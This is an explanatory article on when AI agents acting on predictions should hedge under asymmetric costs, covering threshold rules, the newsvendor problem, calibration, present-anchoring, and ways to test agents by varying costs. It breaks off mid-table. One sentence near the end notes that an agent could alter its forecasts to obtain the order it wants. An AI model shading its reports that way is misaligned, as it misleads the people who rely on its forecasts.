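# When an AI agent should hedge against its own confident predictions under asymmetric costs

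## Why a confident prediction does not settle what to do

Hedging means choosing an action that gives up some expected gain if a prediction is right in order to lose less if it is wrong, or that leans toward the less harmful kind of error. A household hedges when it insures against a fire it does not expect. AI agents, programs that use a language model or another learned model to choose and carry out actions, face the same kind of choice when they rely on predictions to order supplies, approve payments or schedule repairs. Even a very confident prediction does not by itself determine the right action, because a mistake in one direction may do far more harm than a mistake in the other.

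### Prediction, action and cost

A prediction gives an event a *probability*, from 0 (it will not happen) to 1 (it certainly will). A cost measures how much worse off a given action and outcome leave the agent or the people it works for. Costs need not be financial. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness. The *expected cost* of an action is its average cost over many similar occasions, calculated by multiplying the cost in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding the results.

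Costs are *asymmetric* when a mistake in one direction is worse than a mistake in the other. *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger, 1999) gives everyday examples: reaching the airport ten minutes late is worse than reaching it ten minutes early, and booking a lecture room with twenty seats too few is worse than booking one with twenty too many. So a traveller who trusts an estimate that the drive will take an hour still allows more than an hour for it.

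### The threshold for two actions

Suppose an agent buys drugs for a clinic that is switching to a new drug. The agent is 95% sure that no patient will need the old drug next month, and it can order a small reserve of it or none. A reserve that nobody needs costs the clinic 1 unit. If a patient needs the old drug and the clinic has none, that costs 50 units more than if the clinic had it.

The expected cost is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 with the reserve and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 without it. The agent should order the reserve, even though it is right that the reserve will almost certainly go to waste. In a hundred such months, it would waste about 95 units on reserves and avoid losses of about 250.

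The general rule takes three lines. Let p be the probability of the event, c_FP the cost of guarding against it needlessly (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of failing to guard when it comes (a false negative). Guarding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and not guarding has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Guarding is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

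p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*, at which the two actions have equal expected cost. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the same proof and calls it a standard result in Bayes decision theory, the branch of statistics for choosing actions by their expected loss. For the clinic, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the agent should stop ordering the reserve only once it is more than about 98% sure of its prediction.

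| Confidence that no patient will need the drug | Expected cost with a reserve | Expected cost without | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 5.00 | reserve |
| 95% | 0.95 | 2.50 | reserve |
| 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | reserve, barely |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 | no reserve |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.05 | no reserve |

Most people would call both 95% and 99% "nearly sure", but here the agent should order the reserve at 95% and not at 99%. Ordering it at 99% would be over-hedging, which means paying more for protection than the chance and size of the loss warrant.

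The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. When the costs are equal, the threshold is one half, and the agent should act on the more likely outcome. Acting needlessly can also be the more costly error. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small language models can apply the rule, and includes a case in which acting needlessly costs ten times as much as failing to act. The threshold in that case is 10/11, so the agent should hold back until it is about 91% sure that the event is coming.

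The same suspicion of fraud can justify refusing one card payment and approving another. In an example of Elkan's, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Wrongly refusing a $1,000 payment therefore leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving it, and wrongly approving one leaves the bank $1,020 worse off than refusing it. The bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or 3.8%, even though a payment with a 5% chance of fraud is 95% likely to be legitimate. For a $50 payment the threshold is 23%, so the bank should approve it at the same 5% suspicion.

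Weather forecasters arrived at the rule early. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. In the forecasters' version, protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes, going unprotected costs L if it does, and the user should protect when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This is equivalent to the clinic's rule: a needless precaution costs C, a missing one costs L − C more than taking it would have, and C/(C + L − C) is C/L. Richardson collected ratios that earlier studies had estimated for real trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At that last ratio, a road authority should grit its roads even when the forecaster is 85% sure they will stay free of ice. In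 his reading, low ratios seem to be more common than high ones, which would make preparing for the less likely outcome routine in these trades.

He also measured what users lose when a forecaster gives them only a yes or no. In a test on five-day rain forecasts, users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6 did no better with the yes/no version than they would have by knowing only how often it rains. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users because each could apply their own threshold.

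Doctors know the rule as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), with H in place of c_FP and B in place of c_FN.

The costs need as much care as the probability. The decision depends on the difference between the two actions within each outcome, so both figures for an outcome must start from the same baseline. Suppose a bank forgoes a profit of 1 when it turns away a good borrower and loses 5 when it lends to a bad one. It should refuse a loan when the chance of default exceeds 1/6. An analyst who enters the profit twice, once as a cost of refusing and once as a gain from lending, doubles that difference and raises the threshold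 to 2/7. The bank then lends to people whose chance of default is between 1/6 and 2/7, whom it should turn away. Elkan takes the figures 1 and 5 from a published cost table for German borrowers, which he criticises for mixing baselines. The table gives wrong totals for the bank's accounts, but its threshold of 1/6 is still correct because the difference within each outcome is correct.

Some conditions, such as a recurrent blood clot, are themselves the event that treatment should prevent. A doctor who applies the classic formula to them counts that event twice, once in the probability and once in the losses. For these cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues replace the threshold for the disease with one for the event. Under their rule, a doctor treats when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents.

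### What calibration adds

The arithmetic uses the agent's probability as stated. That is safe if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 90% of the events to which it gives 90% occur. We can tell whether an agent is calibrated from a long record of its predictions, but not from a single one.

Calibration is the property a user of the threshold rule needs. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) relates calibration to *swap regret*, which is how much lower a decision-maker's losses would have been, in hindsight, if they had replaced one action with another every time they took it. A clinic has swap regret if it would have done better by ordering a reserve in all the months when it ordered none. Predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them as though they were true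 has any swap regret, whatever losses that person faces. A hospital, a road authority and a bank can therefore use the same calibrated probabilities, each with its own threshold.

Calibrated predictions are not necessarily good ones. As *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out, a forecaster who always gives the average rate is calibrated, but calibration can fail once the user takes account of other facts available at the time. Suppose patients need the old drug in 5% of months. An agent that reports 5% every month is calibrated, and a clinic that trusts it orders a reserve every month, at an average cost of 0.95. But suppose the appointment book indicates a 23% chance in one month out of five and a 0.5% chance in the other four, which also averages 5%. An agent that reads the book orders the reserve only in the risky months, and the average cost falls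 to about 0.35. Always hedging may be the best response to a vague forecast, but a sharper forecast can remove most of the need to hedge.

### When the decision is an amount

Many decisions are about how much to do. The standard model is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come, and leftover papers lose their value by evening. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of that field, credits the idea to Edgeworth, who applied it to banking in 1888, and its general form to Arrow and colleagues in 1951.

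Let c_u be the cost of each unit short and c_o the cost of each unit left over, and build up the order one unit at a time. If the order stands at Q, one more unit saves c_u when demand exceeds Q and wastes c_o when it does not. Adding units pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected waste, and it stops paying at the quantity where

probability that demand is no higher than Q = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

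*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the rule in this form. It is the threshold rule applied to each unit in turn, so the newsvendor keeps adding units until the chance of needing the next one has dropped to c_o/(c_u + c_o).

Suppose the clinic's agent is ordering a drug in regular use. It forecasts demand of 100 packs, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, and demand follows the bell-shaped normal curve. A missing pack costs nine times as much as a surplus one, so the order should have a 90% chance of covering demand. *Inventory*, Gershwin's (2016) lecture for engineering students at MIT, shows that the right order is the mean plus the standard deviation times the point on the standard normal curve below which 90% of cases lie. That point is 1.28, so the order is 100 + 20 × 1.28, or about 126 packs.

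The agent still expects demand of 100. It orders 126 knowing that packs will be left over nine times out of ten, so an auditor who compared orders with sales would usually find the order too high. If the costs were reversed, the agent would order 74. A wider spread in demand moves the order further from the forecast, up if a shortage costs more than a surplus and down if it costs less. With a standard deviation of 40, the agent would order 151 instead of 126.

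### Why the best forecast may be a biased one

Forecasting researchers reached the same conclusion independently. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, observed that classical theory measures the cost of an error by its square, so a forecast that is too high costs as much as one that is too low by the same amount. In economics and management, however, costs are often asymmetric. He proposed adding a constant to the forecast and proved that, under fairly general conditions, the constant is zero when costs are symmetric. When they are not, the best forecast is generally *biased*, meaning that it is deliberately too high or too low on average, as with the clinic's 26 extra packs.

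Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, pointed out that adding a constant margin to a forecast is enough only while uncertainty stays constant, which it often does not in economic and financial data. They showed that when each unit of over- or under-prediction has a fixed cost, the best forecast is the newsvendor quantity. When costs on one side grow roughly exponentially, the best margin grows with the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin.

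Their formulas also show how much the wrong bias costs. If a surplus pack costs 1 and a missing pack 9, ordering the plain forecast of 100 costs the clinic about 80 a month on average, against 35 for ordering 126. If demand becomes steadier, with a standard deviation of 5, the best order falls to 106 and costs about 9. An agent that kept its old margin of 26 would then cost the clinic about 26, more than the 20 it would cost with no margin at all. So a hedge that was right when demand was uncertain can become too large even if the forecast and the costs per pack stay the same.

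A forecast biased to account for particular costs is useful only to someone with those costs. If a forecasting agent reports 126 and a purchasing agent takes this biased forecast for the mean and adds its own margin, the clinic ends up with about 151 packs. Granger concluded in 1999 that forecasters should generally supply the whole distribution of possible outcomes and let users work out the number that suits them. Similarly, Elkan advises training classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, on the data as they stand to estimate probabilities, then using the costs in a separate calculation to decide what to do.

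### What the rules take for granted

An agent that applies either rule needs to know the costs, though often only roughly. At a 5% chance of need, the clinic's reserve is worth keeping if lacking the drug costs more than 19 times as much as a wasted reserve, so managers who are unsure whether the ratio is 30 or 80 can still decide. But the agent does need some figure for each cost. In a case that Yamin and colleagues constructed, an agent must decide whether to offer academic support to a failing student. If needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout 1,000, the threshold is 9%. If nobody states the cost of needless support, there is no threshold and no action is justified. Costs also depend on who is weighing them. In the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who weighs the harms of a treatment twice as heavily as the doctor does has twice the threshold. The arithmetic does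 not determine who should supply the figures or what an agent should do without them.

The probability also has to be trustworthy, and in this example underestimating the need does more harm than overestimating it. If the true chance of need is 5% and the agent believes 1%, it skips the reserve, and the clinic's expected cost is 2.5 instead of 0.95. If the true chance is 1% and the agent believes 5%, it keeps the reserve, and the expected cost is 0.99 instead of 0.5. Overconfidence therefore adds 1.55 to the expected cost, about three times the 0.49 added by an equal error in the other direction. This raises the question of when an agent should doubt its own 99% confidence.

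Both rules suit a decision-maker who cares only about the average, whom Richardson calls risk-neutral. At 99% confidence, dropping the reserve saves the clinic 0.49 a month on average, but the clinic loses 50 in about one month out of a hundred. A hospital group that places thousands of such orders can absorb those losses, while a clinic that would close after a single loss of 50 might prefer to keep paying for the reserve. Expected cost alone cannot determine how much that clinic should be willing to pay.

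## Anchoring on the present, and how to tell it from a hedge

An agent that orders less than it expects to need may be hedging, or it may have failed to act on its own forecast. *Present-anchoring* means staying closer to the choice that suits today's conditions than uncertainty about the future, the costs of error or the cost of changing course can justify. It can look like caution, and an agent can describe it that way when asked for a reason. Distinguishing it from hedging takes some arithmetic and usually evidence from more than one decision.

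### A stocking example

A clinic used 100 packs of a drug this month. A neighbouring clinic is about to close, so the agent that orders the drug predicts demand of 200 packs next month, with a standard deviation of 20. The drug spoils quickly, and a surplus pack costs three times as much as a missing one. By the newsvendor rule, the order should have a 1/(1 + 3) chance, or 25%, of covering demand. The agent should therefore order about 187 packs, which is 0.67 standard deviations below the forecast, and the 13-pack difference is the hedge.

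Suppose the agent orders 150 instead. Hedging is an implausible explanation, even though this order is also below the forecast and the agent could defend it by saying that surplus packs are expensive. An order of 150 is 2.5 standard deviations below the forecast and has only a 0.62% chance of covering demand. It would be right only if a surplus pack cost about 160 times as much as a missing one (0.9938/0.0062), and the real ratio is three. Counting the cost of a missing pack as 1, ordering 150 costs the clinic about 50 on average, compared with 25 for ordering 187 and 32 for ordering 200 with no hedge.

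Anchoring on the present can distort the agent's *belief* or its *action*, and either could produce this order. The agent's forecast may have moved too little from current conditions. If it really expects about 163 packs, 150 is the right order for that forecast, and the mistake is in how it weighed the evidence. Alternatively, the agent may expect 200 but choose its order by adjusting upwards from this month's 100 and stopping too soon. Both faults can occur together. If the forecast moves only halfway, to 150, the order that fits it is 137, and an agent that then goes only halfway from 100 to 137 orders 118.

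Different records expose the two forms. An anchored belief shows up when we compare forecasts with outcomes: in months when demand changes, it keeps changing by more than the agent predicted. An anchored action shows up when we compare each order with the one that the agent's own forecast and costs imply. A simple measure is the share of the distance that the agent covers:

(actual order − today's level) / (right order − today's level).

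For the order of 150, this is 50/87, or about 58%. The remedies also differ, because a better forecast does little for an agent that doesn't act on the one it has.

### Where the idea comes from

The belief form comes from experiments on how people estimate numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used the word *anchoring* for the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

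The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. The same researchers gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, apparently because students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there.

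This month's demand is usually good evidence about next month's, unlike a wheel-of-fortune number used as an anchor for a question about the United Nations. So a forecast close to the present is an error only when it is closer than the evidence supports.

The action form is closer to *status quo bias*, the tendency to stay with the option already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students questionnaires about invented decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read a neutral version that listed the options as equals. Others read that one option was already in place, for instance that a great-uncle had left them a portfolio invested largely in one company, and that changing it would cost almost nothing. Each option was the current one for some students and an alternative for others.

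From the pooled answers, they estimated that an option chosen 50% of the time in a neutral choice between two would be chosen 59% of the time if it were the current option and 41% if it were the alternative. Among four equally popular options, the current one would be chosen 38.5% of the time instead of 25%. Past decisions also influenced the quantities people chose. Students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. They all had the same information about needs, but read different figures for what the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. The difference between the new allocations was nearly a quarter of the difference between the old ones.

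One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's tasks closely resembles the position of an agent that expects conditions to change. Students chose an airline's fleet for one year and then for the next, with a forecast of good or bad business each time and no cost of switching. In one version, when the forecast was bad, 62% of first-time choosers took the large fleet, against 79% of those who had just chosen for a good year. When the forecast was good, 87% of first-time choosers took it, against 66% of those who had just chosen for a bad year. But the effect was statistically significant in only two of the task's four versions, and in one of the others the differences were in the opposite direction.

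They also warned that keeping the same choice does not prove bias. In one version, 79% of students kept their fleet after the forecast turned from good to bad, but some may have preferred that fleet whatever the forecast. Evidence of bias comes from comparing people who face the same forecast from different starting points.

The questionnaires posed hypothetical choices with no money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real ones. Among Harvard employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan in 1986, compared with 23% of those who had enrolled in the previous two years. The newcomers served as a control group because they had no existing choice to defend. Long-standing members may have had good reasons to stay, such as keeping their doctor, so this comparison is weaker evidence of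 bias than the experiments. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication, repeated four of the original questions with online samples of 311 and 316 people and found strong support for the bias in three of the questions.

### How people order when they know the odds

A bad order can come from a wrong forecast or from a mistake in turning the forecast into an order. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) ruled out wrong forecasts by telling participants the odds of each level of demand. In their first experiment, 33 business students each placed 30 orders for an imaginary product that sold for 12 francs and was worthless if unsold. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300.

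In the high-profit half of the rounds, each unit cost 3 francs, so a missed sale lost 9 francs and a leftover unit lost 3. The best order was 225. In the low-profit half, each unit cost 9 francs, which swapped the two losses and made the best order 75. The students ordered 177 and 134 on average. In both cases they moved from mean demand, 150, toward the best order, but they covered only about a third of the distance in the high-profit case and a fifth in the low-profit case. Ordering these amounts would reduce expected profit by 5% in the high-profit case and by 61% in the low-profit case. The students saw their results after every round, but their average orders did not improve.

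Exchanging the costs ruled out several explanations that a single condition would have left open. People who dislike risk or waste should order too little in both cases, and people who hate running out should order too much in both. The students ordered too little in one case and too much in the other. But they might still have been avoiding risk when they stood to gain and seeking it when they stood to lose, so Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment. Some of its 44 students faced demand between 901 and 1,200, where no sensible order could lose money. The best orders in the two cases were 1,125 and 975, and the students averaged 1,093 and 1,022, the same pattern as before. All of them had studied the newsvendor problem the year before.

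The experiments left two explanations that they could not separate. The students may have started from mean demand and adjusted too little, or they may have disliked ordering a number that turned out to be wrong, which also pulls orders towards the mean. The difference matters for an AI agent. If a manager judges each order by how far it missed actual sales, an agent that orders close to the mean is responding to a real penalty, but the manager sets that penalty and the clinic would not want to minimise it.

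The students also anchored on the middle of the forecast rather than on the present. An agent with the same habit would hedge too little in the stocking example, ordering between 187 and 200 packs rather than staying near 100. Schweitzer and Cachon did check whether students anchored on the recent past. In the first experiment, students repeated their previous order 64% of the time. When they changed it, they moved towards the last round's demand more than twice as often as away from it. But average orders stayed steady throughout, and the researchers called the support for this habit weak. Their evidence for incomplete adjustment is therefore strong, but their evidence for anchoring on current conditions is much weaker.

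The main result has held up. Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, tested it again at two universities with a target of 40 students at each, and the University of Texas at Dallas's project page lists it as a full replication. Practice may help more than the original experiments suggested. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes a recent paper by Deck under the title "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions". Language models can show such effects too. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reran nine operations experiments on them, including this one. The models often reproduced the human effects but not the spread of human answers.

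### Changing one thing at a time

These experiments suggest a way to test an agent. A tester repeats a decision, changing one feature each time, and compares the agent's orders with those a correct hedge would require.

A tester can **reverse the costs** by keeping the forecast at 200 and today's demand at 100 but making a missing pack cost three times as much as a surplus one. A hedging agent now orders above its forecast, at about 213. An agent with an anchored action stays low because it still starts from 100. If it again moves 58% of the way to the hedged order, it orders 166. That is more than its earlier 150 even though it is anchored, so the tester should conclude that an agent hedges only if its order moves from below the forecast to above it, not merely because the order responds to costs.

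**Making the costs equal** removes any cost reason for the agent to lean either way, so the right order is 200. If the agent still orders well below 200, something other than the stated costs is lowering the order. This version avoids calculating points on a normal curve, because the right order under a symmetric forecast is the forecast itself.

The tester can also restore the original costs and change the present, telling the agent that the clinic used 300 packs this month and that demand will fall to 200. A hedging agent still orders 187, because next month's demand and costs are the same as before. An agent that moves only 58% of the way from today's level to 187 orders 234. A hedge against surplus can't explain this order, because it exceeds the agent's own forecast when surplus packs are the expensive ones. The test follows Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method of rotating the options.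 It works only if the forecast is the same in both versions, so the tester should state the mean and the spread instead of leaving the agent to infer them from current demand.

The full set of tests is worth running because every agent in the table except the correct hedger orders 150 at first, each for a different reason.

| Explanation | First order | Equal costs | Costs reversed | Today's demand is 300, original costs |
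|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hedge | 187 | 200 | 213 | 187 |
| Much wider doubt: standard deviation of 74 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 150 |
| About one chance in four that demand will not change | 150 | 192 | 209 | 191 |
| Large unstated cost for every surplus pack | 150 | 150 | 158 | 150 |
| Anchored belief: forecast moves 63% of the way | 150 | 163 | 177 | 223 |
| Anchored action: order moves 58% of the way | 150 | 158 | 166 | 234 |

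An agent may, for example, doubt that the neighbouring clinic will close. If it sees about a 25% chance that demand will stay at 100, then 150 is a correct order at the original costs. The correct order is very sensitive to this probability. A 20% chance would justify an order of 169, and a 30% chance an order of 119. When the costs reverse, the doubting agent orders 209 while the anchored ones stay below 180, so the reversal is needed to tell reasonable doubt from anchoring.

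An unstated cost is harder to detect. If every surplus pack brings a large cost that the tester has not counted, such as trouble with an inspector, the agent keeps ordering low after the reversal, much as an anchored agent does. The tester can tell them apart using the version with today's demand at 300, where the agent avoiding surplus still orders 150 and anchored agents order well above 200. If changing an order is expensive, however, an agent can have good reason to stay near the current level in every version, so the tester has to know that expense or remove it.

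The two anchored agents behave much alike in all four columns, so the tester has to ask for their forecasts to tell them apart. If each agent states the belief it acts on, the one with the anchored belief reports about 163 and the one with the anchored action reports 200.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a related check for status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They devised it for a debate about whether making people more intelligent would do more harm than good. When people think that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask them about lowering it. If they think that would also be bad overall, they have to explain why the present level cannot be improved. If they cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. A quantity that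 can take many values has few points from which a small step in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

Suppose the clinic's manager rejects an order of 110 packs as too high and an order of 90 as too low. The manager could easily explain this if demand were steady at 100. But if the forecast is 200, the manager can't use the costs of error to justify rejecting 110, because every extra pack up to 187 lowers the expected cost.

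The reversal test keeps the present level fixed and reverses the direction of the proposed change, whereas Samuelson and Zeckhauser changed which option was the current one and measured how choices shifted. The test needs no experiment, but it establishes less because it only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord accept several answers to it. Making the change may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, or it may risk a large loss for a small benefit. Some process may also have already brought the quantity to its best level, as evolution probably did for the size of the human heart relative to the body. This last answer fails if conditions have changed since then. A taste for sugar, for example, was useful when food was scarce but is harmful where it is plentiful. Similarly, a planner may have set the clinic's order of 100 at the best level for a demand that the agent now expects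 to end. The test is also less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one.

To deal with transition costs, Bostrom and Ord add a thought experiment in which the status quo changes. A chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's thinking, and a safe therapy raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the higher level must be good, and that it would have been good to reach it directly if the water had never been poisoned. A manager can similarly ask whether anyone would pay to reduce next month's stock to 150 packs if the clinic already held 187.

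### Estimating costs from past errors

Often nobody can rerun an agent's decisions with different costs, and only a record of its forecasts and their outcomes exists. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, asked whether such a record reveals the costs that would make the forecasts rational. They assume that the forecaster's loss belongs to a simple family. Let e be the outcome minus the forecast. The loss is

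α × |e|^p if the forecast was too low, and (1 − α) × |e|^p if it was too high,

where α lies between 0 and 1. A value of one half means that errors in both directions cost the same, and a lower value means that forecasting too high costs more. When p is 1, this is the newsvendor's loss, and α equals c_u/(c_u + c_o), which is 0.25 in the stocking example. When p is 2, large errors count disproportionately, as they do in the squared-error measure that most forecasting studies use.

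With p equal to 2, the simplest estimate of α takes only a few steps. Let U be the total size of the errors in which the forecast was too low, and O the total size of those in which it was too high. Raising every forecast slightly reduces the loss from the low ones in proportion to α × U and increases the loss from the high ones in proportion to (1 − α) × O. At the best forecast the two effects balance:

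α × U = (1 − α) × O, so α = O / (O + U).

If a forecaster's forecasts that were too low missed by 60 units in total and those that were too high missed by 40, α is 0.4. The forecaster behaves as though forecasting too high were 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as costly as forecasting too low.

This calculation always yields some value of α, so it cannot show on its own that a forecaster is irrational. But a forecaster with stable costs should hedge the same way after good news as after bad. Elliott and colleagues test this by weighting the errors by facts the forecaster already knew, such as the last error or the latest change in the forecast, and checking whether a single α balances all the weighted sums. If the values needed differ by more than chance would produce, no loss function in this family can explain the forecasts.

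A forecaster anchored on the present should fail such a test, given enough data. Suppose its forecasts are mostly too low in months when demand is rising (U = 90, O = 10) and mostly too high in months when demand is falling (U = 10, O = 90). Over the whole record, α is 0.5 and the average error is zero, so the forecaster looks unbiased and seems to have symmetric costs. But the rising months require an α of 0.1 and the falling months an α of 0.9, and no fixed costs can explain both. The pattern appears only when someone separates the months by a trend that the forecaster could have seen at the time.

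In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), the same researchers applied the method to predictions of US output growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They studied 108 forecasters who had each taken part for at least 20 quarters, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes symmetric costs, rejected unbiased forecasting for 29 of them at the 5% level. Taken at face value, this suggests that more than a quarter of the forecasters used information badly.

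Most of these rejections disappeared once the researchers allowed for asymmetric costs. They tried seven sets of known facts. With two of these sets, the test rejected rationality for 7 and 5 forecasters, and about five rejections would be expected by chance among 108 rational forecasters. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so the required asymmetry was modest. A forecaster could plausibly find it somewhat worse to predict growth that does not arrive than to miss growth that does. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with a well-known puzzle in finance, in which the standard model fits past stock returns only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. The order of 150 packs has the same problem, because it requires an implausibly high cost ratio of 160.

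Some evidence against rationality remained, and it was strongest when the researchers used the latest change in each forecast. That change is one of the facts most likely to show whether people revise their forecasts too little or too much.

They also looked for evidence that the estimated costs were real, using a different survey that records where its forecasters work. Academics have less reason than bankers or company economists to fear one kind of error more than the other, and their values of α were closer to one half. When costs were assumed to be symmetric, the test rejected rationality at the 10% level for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry forecasters and 6 of the 15 bank forecasters. The groups are far too small to be conclusive, but the differences are in the direction we would expect if the costs were real.

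### Why one action is never enough

All these tests are difficult because different combinations of costs and beliefs can justify the same action. Take any order Q, and let F be the chance that demand will be no higher than Q. If F is neither 0 nor 1, Q is the best order when a surplus pack costs (1 − F)/F times as much as a missing one. Even an order of 100 against the forecast of 200 is best if a surplus pack costs about 3.5 million times as much as a missing one. If the costs are fixed, some forecast will make Q the best order. Someone who can choose both the costs and the forecast afterwards can therefore defend almost any single action. The exception is an action that does worse than an available alternative whatever happens, such as paying more for the same packs on the same terms.

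Several decisions narrow the possibilities, because the same costs have to explain them all, but a hedge and an anchor can still cancel each other out. If missing packs are the expensive ones, the right order in the stocking example is 213. If the agent starts from today's 100 and moves only 88% of the way to 213, it orders 200, exactly its forecast. An auditor who looked only at that order would find neither a hedge nor an anchor, although the agent hedged and then lost the benefit by adjusting too little. Elliott and colleagues show that a bias as large as 3.5 standard errors can go almost undetected in the standard test of forecasts if asymmetric costs happen to offset it. They also warn that their own test probably has little power to detect irrationality in records as short as those in the survey, so a forecaster may pass it only because they have made too few forecasts.

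Measuring the costs and the beliefs separately removes much of this freedom. The clinic can take the cost of spoiled and missing packs from its accounts before anyone looks at the orders. Elliott and colleagues also call for data on what forecast errors cost. The agent can record its forecast before it learns the costs or considers how much to buy. Schweitzer and Cachon, like Elkan, recommend separating the forecast from the decision, but they warn that managers who know how a formula will turn their forecasts into orders may alter the forecasts to get the order they want. An agent could do the same, which would move the lean from the order into the forecast. Comparing the forecasts with actual demand over enough months can expose it.

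## When staying put or waiting is rational

An agent that expects conditions to change may still be right to keep the current arrangement, even if errors in either direction are equally harmful. The burden of switching may outweigh the likely benefit. The change may also be irreversible, or better information may be about to arrive, and these last two reasons are strongest when both apply.

### The cost of switching

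Suppose a clinic can buy supplies under contract A, which suits today's demand, or contract B, which suits the demand its agent predicts. The contract that turns out to fit is worth 10 more than the other, so either error costs 10, and switching contracts costs 4. Let p be the probability that demand changes. If the clinic has A, switching to B gains 10p − 10(1 − p) − 4 on average, which is positive when p is above 70%. If the clinic has B, the agent should switch to A only when p is below 30%. Between 30% and 70%, it should keep whichever contract is in place.

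Two agents with the same forecast and costs can make different choices and both be right, because they start from different contracts.

Switching costs justify staying put only up to a point. An agent that keeps contract A when it is 90% sure of the change acts as though switching cost at least 8, twice the real figure, and present-anchoring becomes a more likely explanation. The range of inaction also narrows when the benefits last longer. If the right contract is worth 10 a month for four months, the two thresholds are 45% and 55%.

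When the decision is an amount, the right response depends on whether changing it has a flat cost or a cost per unit. For example, a clinic might have a standing order for 100 packs of a drug, face demand with a standard deviation of 20, and lose 1 for each pack missing or left over. If any change to the order costs a flat 10, the agent should keep the order at 100 when the forecast is between about 76 and 124, and otherwise change it to match the forecast. If the supplier instead charges 0.5 for each pack added or removed, the agent should stop short of the forecast. With a forecast of 200, it should order about 187, because each pack beyond that reduces the expected loss by less than 0.5.

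This can look like anchoring, but the shortfall follows a different pattern. The agent paying the charge stops 13 packs short of the forecast whether its standing order was 100 or 50. An anchored agent that moves only 58% of the way from its standing order to the forecast stops 42 packs short in the first case and 63 in the second.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Now suppose that a switch costs 10, which the agent cannot recover, and returns 15 if the predicted change comes and nothing if it does not. Switching now is worth 15p − 10 on average, which is positive when p is above 67%. If the agent waits, it learns whether the change is coming, but the delay reduces the return to 13. It then switches only if the change is coming, so waiting is worth 3p. Switching now is better only when

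15p − 10 > 3p, or p > 10/12, about 83%.

| Confidence that the change will come | Value of switching now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.0 | 1.8 | wait |
| 70% | 0.5 | 2.1 | wait |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | wait |
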